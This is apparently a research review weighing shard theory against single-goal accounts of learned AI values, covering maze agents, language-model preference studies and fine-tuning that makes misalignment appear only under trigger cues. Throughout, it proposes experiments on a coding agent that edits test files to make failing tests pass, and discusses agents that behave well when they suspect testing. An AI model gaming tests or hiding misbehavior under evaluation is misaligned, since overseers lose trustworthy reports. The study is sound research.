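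The differences that separate the accounts are more than ten times their standard errors, so 40 runs are plenty if the effects in real agents are this large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as the lock lowering the rate from 90% to 80%, the experimenter would need about 200 runs per condition. Even if the agent never pursues the outcome in 40 runs, its true rate of pursuing it without the cue could be as high as about 7%.

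The condition with neither a failing test nor an open file guards against mistaking two habits for a goal. An agent might have one habit of editing test files when a test fails and another of editing them when instructions mention a score. Its cheating rates might be 90, 5, 85 and 5 percent. Without the last figure, the experimenter would know that the agent cheats in both jobs but not that its method is equally rigid in both.

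An agent with two shards, one that seeks passing results during repairs and another that seeks approval during writing, is harder to rule out because it could match the single-goal column exactly. The experimenter could then test how the agent trades gains in one context against losses in the other. An agent with one goal should accept a lower score on a repair in return for a larger gain on the manual, and should make the same trade whichever job it is doing.

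Real results would probably be messier than any of the three columns. Pope and Turner's juice-shard includes the old grabbing reflex, and a test-passing shard could similarly include the habit of editing the file. The agent might then try the locked file several times before looking for a way around it, and if a short time limit ended the test first, the agent would seem to be acting from habit. It helps to record the order of its attempts as well as whether it succeeds.

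### Finding out which outcome a shard steers toward

Devaluation worked for Adams and Dickinson because they knew that pressing the lever produced food. But an edit to a test file produces several results at once. The test program prints "passed", the score goes up, the user is pleased and the session ends. A shard could have formed around any of these.

If the experimenter tells the agent that test results no longer affect its score and the agent keeps editing, either a habit or a shard that steers toward the printed word "passed" would explain it, since the agent can still get that word to print. If the agent stops, it may want a high score in every context, or it may have a shard for high scores that is active only when it is coding. The experimenter can't identify a shard from either result without knowing which outcome to devalue.

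To find out which outcome the agent values, an experimenter can offer the candidates separately while the triggering context is in place. In the middle of a failing repair, for example, the agent might have to choose between two changes. One makes the program print "passed" but doesn't change the score, because a hidden copy of the tests determines it. The other raises the score but leaves the failure message on the screen. Similar choices can isolate the other two candidates, the user's thanks and the end of the session. The four candidates form six pairs, so 40 runs per pair would take 240 runs. If the agent consistently chooses the printed result, that result is the best candidate, although the agent might instead value something that always comes with it.

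The experimenter can then devalue that outcome through further training, in sessions where a printed "passed" comes just before a penalty and the agent has no test files to edit. This corresponds to making the rats ill away from the lever. When the agent faces a failing test again, without any feedback, it should edit less if it was seeking the printed result, but keep editing as before if it was acting from habit.

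If values depend on context, as the shard account holds, an agent may lose a value in one context and keep it in another. It could learn to avoid printed passes in the penalty sessions but still seek them when repairing code, which would make a shard look like a habit. The penalty sessions should include some coding work, and the experimenter should use a simple choice during a repair to check that the agent now avoids the printed result there too.

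### What can spoil the inference

An agent that fails to take a detour may not know how to find one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem. In its experiments, a language model had to move through grids of open squares and walls to a goal square. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and more cluttered, but this is not evidence that it had stopped pursuing the goal. To check that the layout itself made no difference, the researchers also mirrored and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which doesn't change the difficulty.

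For the coding agent, the simplest control is to explicitly tell a separate copy to make the locked test pass by any means. The experimenter should use only detours that such copies find almost every time, in both the manual job and the repair. Otherwise, a lack of skill at the manual job could be mistaken for a shard switching off.

The agent may also fail to notice its opportunity, for example by never opening the notes about tonight's test run. Its good behavior during the manual job would then not be evidence about its aims. Arghal and colleagues avoided such problems by letting the model see the whole grid. That remedy is awkward here because drawing attention to the failing test brings back the cue, as would asking the agent beforehand what it knows about the tests. But an experimenter can let a language model finish its run, copy it in that state, and ask the copy what it knows. The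 question can't affect the original run, which is already over, whereas answering it would change a rat or a person.

A different reading of the instructions could produce the same results as a shard. An agent writing a manual may think the test files are outside its task and leave them alone, even if it would take any shortcut in the manual itself. The experimenter can add the same two sentences to the instructions for both jobs, one allowing the agent to edit any file in the project and one requiring the tests to match the written description. The experimenter can then ask copies of the agent whether they think the user would accept an edit to the tests. If they consider the edit acceptable in the repair job but improper in the manual job, the agent still takes the instructions to permit different things in the two jobs.

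An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to control. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or even fail an evaluation, to serve those goals. A manual job with a convenient hint about tonight's tests may look more staged than an ordinary repair. An agent with a single goal might then hold back only during the manual job and look as if it had a shard. It would help to build both jobs from real projects, have other copies of the agent rate how artificial each one looks, and revise the jobs until the ratings match. The experimenter could also add obvious signs of an evaluation to both jobs and see how much the rates fall. These steps don't rule out an agent that conceals its suspicions, so a low rate without the cue is less convincing in models that are good at recognizing tests.

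The cue may also attract the agent when no outcome is at stake. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. A coding experiment could include an old test file that no program runs any more. If the agent edits that file as readily as the live one, it is responding to how the file looks.

The remaining problem is an agent with a single, permanent goal that mentions the context, such as "tests should pass whenever I am repairing code". In the two-by-two experiment it behaves exactly like an agent with a shard. But the two differ in which context counts:

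shard: a(c_now) · b(o)

goal that mentions the context: a(c_then) · b(o)

Here a is a context's weight and b is the bid on the outcome o. The agent decides in context c_now, and the outcome will occur in context c_then. The two contexts are the same during a repair, so the experimenter has to separate them in time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight is 0.9 for repairs and 0.05 for manuals, and that the bids are 10 for a passing result and 1 for saving effort. During the manual job, the agent can unlock a test file that it will want to edit in tomorrow's repair. An agent with the goal scores unlocking at 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 1 for saving effort, so it unlocks the file. With the shard instead, the score is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the agent leaves the file locked.

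Thinking about tomorrow's repair could activate the shard, though, and in this example an activation just above 0.1 would be enough. The reverse offer is less vulnerable to this problem. During a repair, the agent is offered the chance to arrange for another test to pass tomorrow, when it will be writing a manual. The active shard bids 9, so the agent makes the arrangement. Under the goal account, the arrangement is worth only 0.5 because no repair will be under way when the test passes. If an agent accepts this offer during a repair but rejects the original one while writing a manual, that would be good evidence for a shard.

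### The marks of an activated goal

Psychologists have faced a similar problem in research on *priming*, in which a word or picture affects what a person does next. Reading "nurse" makes people quicker to recognize "doctor" without involving a goal. Other experiments seemed to show that words such as "win" and "succeed" activate a goal of doing well. But these words might only bring an idea or a familiar routine to mind, which could also improve performance. Förster, Liberman and Friedman tried to distinguish goal priming from other kinds systematically in *Seven principles of goal activation* (2007).

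A goal should affect people more if they value its outcome, and less once they have reached it. Until then, it should keep them working despite obstacles and bring them back to the task after an interruption. The mere accessibility of an idea explains none of this well, and would normally fade with time. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that achievement words had a larger effect on performance after a five-minute delay. Later experiments in the same paper tested for persistence and for resumption after an interruption.

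The experimental evidence is poor. Bargh's participants found more words in puzzles if they had first worked on a puzzle containing achievement words. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated this with 98 students, who averaged 17.8 words after the achievement puzzle and 19.4 after a neutral one. This difference was in the opposite direction from Bargh's and small enough to be chance. A second experiment, with 66 students, included the five-minute delay and also found no effect. Harris and colleagues did not try to replicate the experiments on persistence and resumption.

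Reviews of the wider literature disagree sharply. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. Lowering the value of the behavior weakened the effect when the primes referred to a behavior or goal, as "achieve" does, but not when they were less specific, such as words about religion. This pattern resembles outcome devaluation. Dai and colleagues also describe an earlier review, by Weingarten and colleagues, that found stronger effects for valued primes, particularly when participants had no opportunity to satisfy the goal. Both results would be expected if some primes activate goals.

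But the result of a review depends on which studies are published. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications from social priming, a broader field that includes goal priming. Of the 18 replications that involved an original author, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations.

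Workplace studies have a similar weakness. In one, a photograph of a woman winning a race appeared to raise a call center's fundraising by nearly 30%. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) combined 13 field studies and found an average effect of 0.64. Correcting for unpublished results reduced this to 0.30, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero, and another correction gave a negative estimate. With about 30 people per group, a typical study would have had only a 31% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30.

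Defenders of goal priming have since reported an average of 0.44 across 43 effects in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects to relying on such averages, because a review of biased studies is itself biased. The independent replications are better evidence, since their results don't depend on which original studies were published. Goal priming therefore gives shard theory little support. The failed replications don't count against the theory either, because a stray word in a puzzle is a far weaker context than a child in a pond or a failing test during a repair.

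The marks are still useful for testing the coding agent. To check whether the agent stops pursuing a result once it has been achieved, the experimenter can have someone else repair the test, leave the old failure message on the agent's screen, and tell the agent about the repair. An agent acting from habit should still respond to the message, while one that seeks a passing result should confirm that the test passes and leave the file alone. This avoids some of the difficulty with devaluation, because the repair can also give the agent its score, the user's thanks and an end to the session.

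To test resumption, the experimenter can interrupt a failing repair with an unrelated request and then let the agent choose its next task. Unlike a person, who has to remember the interrupted task, a language model usually still has the failing test in its transcript, and that cue could restart even a habit. A better test would start a new session with a short note that says only that a repair is unfinished and how to reopen it. A single goal should lead the agent back to the repair if the score is still at stake, while a habit should do nothing until the failing test reappears. A shard should have little influence at first, but if the agent reopens the repair for some other reason and finds its old method blocked, the shard should lead it to look for a new one.

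## Evidence from agents trained in mazes

In 2022, before he turned to experiments, Turner made an informal prediction about an agent trained in mazes where it starts on the left and the exit is always red and somewhere in the right half. He expected training to produce two learned influences, one toward the right and one toward red things, rather than a single search for the exit. In new mazes, the agent would go right when it saw nothing red and toward a red square when it saw one, and it would do both competently.

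The agent's competence in unfamiliar mazes matters because a habit of repeating particular moves would fail there. But the prediction doesn't distinguish shards from a single goal, since an agent with one fixed ranking, red squares first and the right-hand side second, would behave the same way. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to use mazes that offer both options and test whether the agent's choice depends on something a fixed ranking leaves out.

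### The mouse and the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. In one version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers then put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of an unintended outcome in situations unlike those in training.

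The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often in fully random mazes, but the corner still had some influence on them until the region was quite large.

Turner's team chose to study an agent trained with cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. If the cheese never moves, an agent can earn the full reward just by going to the corner. Turner pointed out that with 25 possible squares, an agent that only went to the corner region would often miss the cheese. The agent they studied reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, so it must have learned to respond to the cheese as well as to the corner.

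### What the team predicted

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast the results before any were published. One question was whether the network had a single objective, several goals that depend on context, or something weirder. One reader gave 80% probability to a single objective, another gave 60% to several goals, and a third gave 99% to something weirder.

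The team had recorded predictions during the project and discussed some of them in its first report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, March 2023). Turner had used shard theory to predict that the mouse would seek cheese more often when the cheese looked closer, even if the walking distance was the same. The first analysis supported this prediction.

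Two other expectations failed. The team thought the mouse would choose the cheese more often at forks near the corner, because those forks resemble the ones in training. The analysis showed the opposite, and the team admitted it was confused. One reader had given the team's expectation only a 35% chance. The team had also expected to find two goals, cheese and corner, and for a while dismissed other behavior as exceptions. But in some mazes the mouse goes to neither, and the team concluded that its goals were richer than those two.

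A commenter on the forecasts advised the team to write down what it expected if a given assumption held and if it failed. Otherwise, the team could easily explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumption. For example, the team later attributed the result at the forks to a statistical artifact. That may well be right, but no one had said beforehand what such a result would mean for shard theory.

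### Predicting the mouse's choice

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give the fuller analysis in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept those in which it had to choose at a fork between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner, excluding mazes with the cheese in the region where it had appeared during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

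They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no result from measured features. Using three distances as features raised the accuracy to 82.4%, and cheese-seeking became less likely as each distance grew.

| Distances used in the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| Fork to cheese in steps, fork to cheese in a straight line, and cheese to corner in a straight line | 82.4% |
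| The same without steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| The same without the straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| The same without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |

Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse pursues several goals depending on context. The improvement in accuracy shows that the mouse isn't choosing at random, but a single goal can also produce predictable choices.

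Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mouse values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, and that each step of delay reduces either value by 5%. The corner is 10 steps from the fork, so it is worth 6 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 3.6. In a maze where the cheese is 12 steps away, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.95¹² ≈ 5.4, and the mouse goes for it. In a maze where the cheese is 24 steps away, it is worth only 2.9, and the mouse goes to the corner. The mouse seeks the cheese only when the cheese is near, even though its values are the same in both mazes.

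That calculation depends only on the number of steps. Suppose the cheese is 12 steps away in two mazes, but its straight-line distance from the fork is two squares in one, where it lies just behind a wall, and 10 squares in the other. A mouse with the fixed values above would have no reason to treat these mazes differently. If the real mouse goes for the cheese more often when it is just behind the wall, the sight of nearby cheese is affecting its choice in a way that the number of steps can't explain, so Turner's prediction about straight-line distance was a good one to test.

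### How strong the straight-line effect is

The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is weak. Leaving this distance out of the regression lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. It also has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, so a regression can easily attribute the influence of one to the other. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner checked for this problem in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023) by refitting the model on many random subsets of the data and features, and the effect kept its direction. But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance made no difference to accuracy.

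They also edited mazes by hand. Lengthening the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distance reliably made the mouse less likely to head for it. Edits that changed the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on 13 agents trained with different cheese regions, with about 550 mazes each. A longer path made cheese-seeking less likely in all 13. A longer straight-line distance made it less likely in nine, made no difference in three and made it slightly more likely in one.

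The single-goal account could explain even a solid effect. The mouse sees the maze as an image and may misjudge the length of a path. If an agent with fixed values judged distance partly by how close the cheese looks, it would underestimate the walk to cheese just behind a wall, and so it would also favor that cheese.

The distance from the cheese to the corner is a much stronger predictor of whether the mouse goes for the cheese, and it had the same effect in all 13 agents. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. A fixed value for cheese, reduced only by the length of the walk, can't explain this difference. Shard theory explains it easily, since the reinforcement that formed the cheese-shard always happened near the corner.

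Grietzer and Turner also came up with a rival explanation. In it, the mouse gains some value at every step from being near the corner, gains a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, prefers to get value sooner, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the run. When the cheese is near the corner, this mouse could collect the bonus without giving up much closeness to the corner. One unchanging set of values would then explain why the number of steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner both had strong effects. Grietzer and Turner doubted that such a model would predict the mouse's choices well, but said it deserved a fair test.

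They also suspected that the mouse's priorities shift as it moves through a maze, which would be hard to reconcile with any fixed set of values. To test this, an experimenter would have to track the mouse's preferences from square to square in the same maze, because statistics from a single fork can't show a shift.

### Finding the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the mouse's network. About halfway through, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

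To test whether the channels mattered, the researchers replaced the activity in all 11 with activity recorded in a different maze. If the cheese was in another place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. So the channels influence the mouse mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese. The contrast was smaller when averaged over every square in 30 mazes, where the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place.

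They could also redirect the mouse by raising one number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The mouse often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near its usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse ran. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. A similar adjustment drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, and the two adjustments still worked when applied together. But adding the cheese adjustment did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner adjustment did not make it avoid the corner.

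A commenter on the March 2023 report asked why the team called these channels part of the mouse's motivation, when they might just encode its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that motivation ultimately has to consist of such mechanical parts, and that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is counts as redirecting its pursuit of cheese. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but if the channels encode a belief, redirecting the mouse doesn't help decide between the three accounts. An agent with a single goal would also go to the wrong place if misled about the cheese, and so would an agent with a reflex to approach anything that looks like cheese. The team never made the cheese worthless to see whether the mouse would lose interest, so its experiments don't rule out a flexible set of approach habits.

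### The proposed bet on stronger agents

Grietzer and Turner thought the mouse's behavior was more "shard-like" than "utility-theoretic", their term for the pursuit of one fixed objective in every situation. One commenter thought the network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. The commenter predicted that describing agents as seeking cheese would become simpler and more accurate as they improved, and that this would happen at or below human ability. Turner answered that the network had enough capacity, since another with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to get the cheese every time in training.

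The commenter proposed testing this with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a world model. It would get the same training, with cheese only near the corner. The commenter gave even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a 20% chance of more than 99%. Turner said a result above 90% would somewhat surprise him and one above 99% would surprise him very much. They did not agree on stakes for a bet.

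This experiment would be informative because it would change only the learner. If a stronger learner looked for cheese everywhere after finding it only near the corner, the mouse's divided behavior would seem to be a limitation of its type of network. Varying the training is less informative. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game in which a coin lay at the end of nearly every level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin itself. But reward for reaching coins in many places should also produce a coin-shard that is active in many places, so both accounts predict this result.

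### One score per object

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to move through random eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Three colors and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent further on each of eight red or black goals. This produced 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. For the later part of the study, they trained more agents in mazes with a second, worthless object, bringing the total to 298.

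Brown and Young tested every agent with pairs of objects, including a color and two shapes that had never been goals. The 24 test objects form 276 pairs, and each agent did 100 runs per pair in different mazes. For each run, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required the resulting choices to be consistent, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, using the Elo formula that chess organizations use to rate players:

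P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

V_A and V_B are the scores of the two objects. If A leads by 200 points, for example, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs that were not near ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73%.

This is good evidence for a stable ranking within these mazes. In one respect it is more convincing than the single scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' stated preferences, because the maze agents had to act on their preferences by going to the objects.

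The rankings depended on training history. An agent's scores, averaged over many objects, indicate how much it values each color and shape. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue things and diamonds, although the later training had rewarded neither. Across the agents trained in two stages, features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their value.

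An agent's existing values also affected what it learned next. When both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the value of red, and the new shape gained much less value than it otherwise would have. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light.

Shape usually mattered more than color, and the cross had the strongest influence. This pattern is probably specific to these networks and objects. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape.

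### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates 10 hidden numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes, instead of the agent's 4.8 million parameters. It treats reinforcement as if it acted on these numbers directly.

The first step is to turn the hidden numbers into values. If φ lists an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others, the value of the object is

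v = φ · S w

where w contains the hidden numbers. S is a table that sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature spills over to others. The values then determine the choice. With objects A and B in the maze, the predicted chance of reaching A is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), in which the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Next, the method simulates training by adjusting w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the training goal. An extra term, weighted by a number τ, keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the adjustments continue until the goal's value reaches about 1/τ.

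The simulation starts the second stage from the w that the first stage produced. It then makes the smallest adjustment to w that raises the new goal to the same value. The other features therefore gain less when one feature already has value.

A simplified case shows how this produces the effects Brown and Young observed. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, there is no spillover, every value starts at 0, and a goal must reach 1.4. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 0.7 each.

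| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 0.7 when the second stage begins, because it is red. The second stage adds the missing 0.7, split equally between red and cross. Given a choice between a green diamond and a green cross, this agent would favor the diamond, even though its latest training was on a cross. If the two stages were swapped, it would favor the cross.

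Finally, Brown and Young chose S, τ and the starting value, 57 numbers in all, to match the observed choices as closely as possible. All 298 agents share these numbers, so any predicted difference between two agents comes from their training histories.

### How well the predictions fit

The table compares the method with simpler ones. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones and is 0 for a perfect prediction. For the last column, Brown and Young fitted each method only to agents with one stage of training, then tested its predictions on agents with two.

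| Method | Loss, fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every result | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Uses only the latest stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Allows no spillover between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses all stages but ignores their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |

Fitting a separate value for every feature in every agent takes 2,980 numbers and reduces the loss only to 0.125. Latent policy gradients achieve about 89% of that improvement over equal chances with 57 numbers. They identify the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs if we exclude near ties, or in 79.0% if we exclude runs that reached neither object. The loss was almost the same for agents that Brown and Young held out of the fitting.

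Predictions based only on the latest training stage are much worse, so earlier training clearly matters. Ignoring the order of the stages makes predictions only slightly worse when the method is fitted to all agents. The order matters when two goals share a color or shape, but it explains a small part of the overall variation. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random starting point and used one type of network, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

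### What a single ranking could hide

Defenders of the single-goal account can point out that one score per object predicts the agents' choices well. Shard theorists can cite the origin of those scores, since training on a new goal added values to the old ones instead of replacing them, much as Pope and Turner describe. But training put little pressure on the old values, because an agent that still liked blue diamonds lost no reward in mazes that contained only a red cross. The survival of these values is therefore weak evidence against the argument that varied training removes stand-ins for reward, since that argument applies when pursuing a stand-in reduces the agent's reward.

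The study was also poorly suited to detecting switching by context, because Brown and Young pooled the 100 runs for each pair of objects. Suppose an agent chose the cross in 95% of mazes where it started at the edge and in 15% of the others, and half of the mazes were of each kind. The pooled figure would be 55%. A lead of 35 points for the cross would fit that figure perfectly, and the results would not show the switching. Pooling would have hidden the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner in the same way.

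The design could reveal the effect of one kind of context, the other object in the maze. If crosses were attractive only next to rings, no single set of scores would fit. The high accuracy shows that such reversals were uncommon. But even with a separate score for every object in every agent, fitted directly to the choices, the loss was 0.092, while chance alone should leave a loss of only about 0.01 with 100 runs per pair. Something besides the scores must affect how often agents reach each object, although it could simply be a tendency to get stuck in certain mazes.

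A modest change to the training would give a fairer test. An experimenter could train some agents to reach red crosses on a white floor and then blue rings on a gray floor, and train others in the opposite order. The two objects would never appear together in training, so the agents could not learn from reward to switch between them. In the test, both objects would appear on each floor. If an agent has a single ranking of the objects, it should prefer the same one on both floors. The shard account predicts that it will lean toward the cross on white and the ring on gray.

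## Evidence from language models

Testing an agent on two floors keeps the choice the same and changes only the setting. Researchers can easily make the same comparison with language models by asking a model one question in the middle of many different tasks.

### The same choices in five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with five models, ranging from Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as "vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. They could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. Across this experiment and a second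 one on utilities, the models made over 1.2 million choices.

For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether each pair of contexts led to different choices. Of the 300 comparisons, 37% were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the writing task shifted the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 and changing the randomness of the model's output in 8 of 150. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least. Larger models gave more coherent answers in Mazeika's study, but a model can be coherent within each context and still make different choices in different contexts.

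The second experiment repeated Mazeika's method with 50 outcomes and fitted a separate scale for each writing task. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). For example, a model that valued saving a life above receiving money when writing a news article also did so when writing for Reddit. But on average, 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

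Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Rates in two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55, though some of that difference is noise, since estimates from limited data vary slightly even when nothing has changed. Still, when writing school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

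These results are evidence against a single-goal account in which the same tradeoffs apply everywhere. They are compatible with a looser version in which broad priorities are stable but tradeoffs vary by context. A model with one constant aim, such as pleasing its readers, could also answer differently on Reddit than in a school essay. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. Role-play is another possible explanation, especially for the video script, which the model writes in the first person for someone else to read aloud.

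The study supports the shard account only in its claim about context. The models chose between descriptions of outcomes, and nothing they wrote could bring those outcomes about. The researchers also didn't know which values training had reinforced in which context, so they couldn't check whether a value was most active in situations like those that formed it.

### Misconduct tied to cues from training

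Researchers can make that check if they do the training themselves. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with cooking. It gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

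They found the same pattern with insecure code, the training data in the best-known case of emergent misalignment. Here the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string or, in the last row, a note that the answer was for teaching.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
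| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the earlier finding that models stay aligned if users explicitly ask for the insecure code. GPT-4.1 stayed aligned only when the questions did not resemble the training requests. The teaching note had a negligible effect on GPT-4o.

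Shard theory predicts this dependence on the training context, which is hard to explain if a model has a single character with the same traits everywhere. But under the theory, a shard that grew from writing insecure code should push toward something connected with insecure code, whereas the cue led these models to give harmful advice, endorse extreme views and lie about unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models had learned "conditional personas", so that the cue switched on a whole character. This is a different middle ground from the one Pope and Turner propose, and it would preserve most of the persona selection model.

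The cues could also be quite superficial. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The instruction was meant to account for the answers so that the model wouldn't take on the character without it, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, and nearly always did with it. They also did so at substantial rates when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character, although the rate varied a lot between training runs. An agent working out what the user wanted should have treated opposite instructions differently, so this looks more like a response to familiar words, as the habit account would predict.

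All these models learned by copying examples, without reward, and they were tested on single answers to questions. They had no result to work toward and no obstacle to get around, so the study can't distinguish a context-dependent value from a context-dependent habit.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning in their experiment, in which chat-style safety training left a model misaligned on agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that the model's misalignment disappeared in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic ones.

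The model had also misbehaved in chat before the safety training, so what depended on context may have been a restraint on misconduct rather than a bad value active only in agentic work. Suppose, using invented numbers and the additive formula from the toddler example, that an influence toward misconduct adds 6 to the score in every context and a restraint subtracts 10 when fully active. If the restraint is 90% active in chat and 20% active in agentic tasks, the score for misconduct is 6 − 9 = −3 in chat and 6 − 2 = 4 in agentic tasks. On this reading, the safety training produced a restraint that is most active in the context where the training took place, as the shard account predicts.

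A single goal explains the result just as well, because a model that seeks reward everywhere, like the one Qi and colleagues trained, could have learned that good behavior earns reward in chat. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would need a chat in which bad behavior clearly earned more reward than good behavior.

### Goals set by the prompt

Other studies give a model a goal and observe how the model pursues it. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, in grids. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference to its performance, so it was not relying on a preferred direction. In every run where a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal square. Fixed sequences of moves can't explain success in so many layouts.

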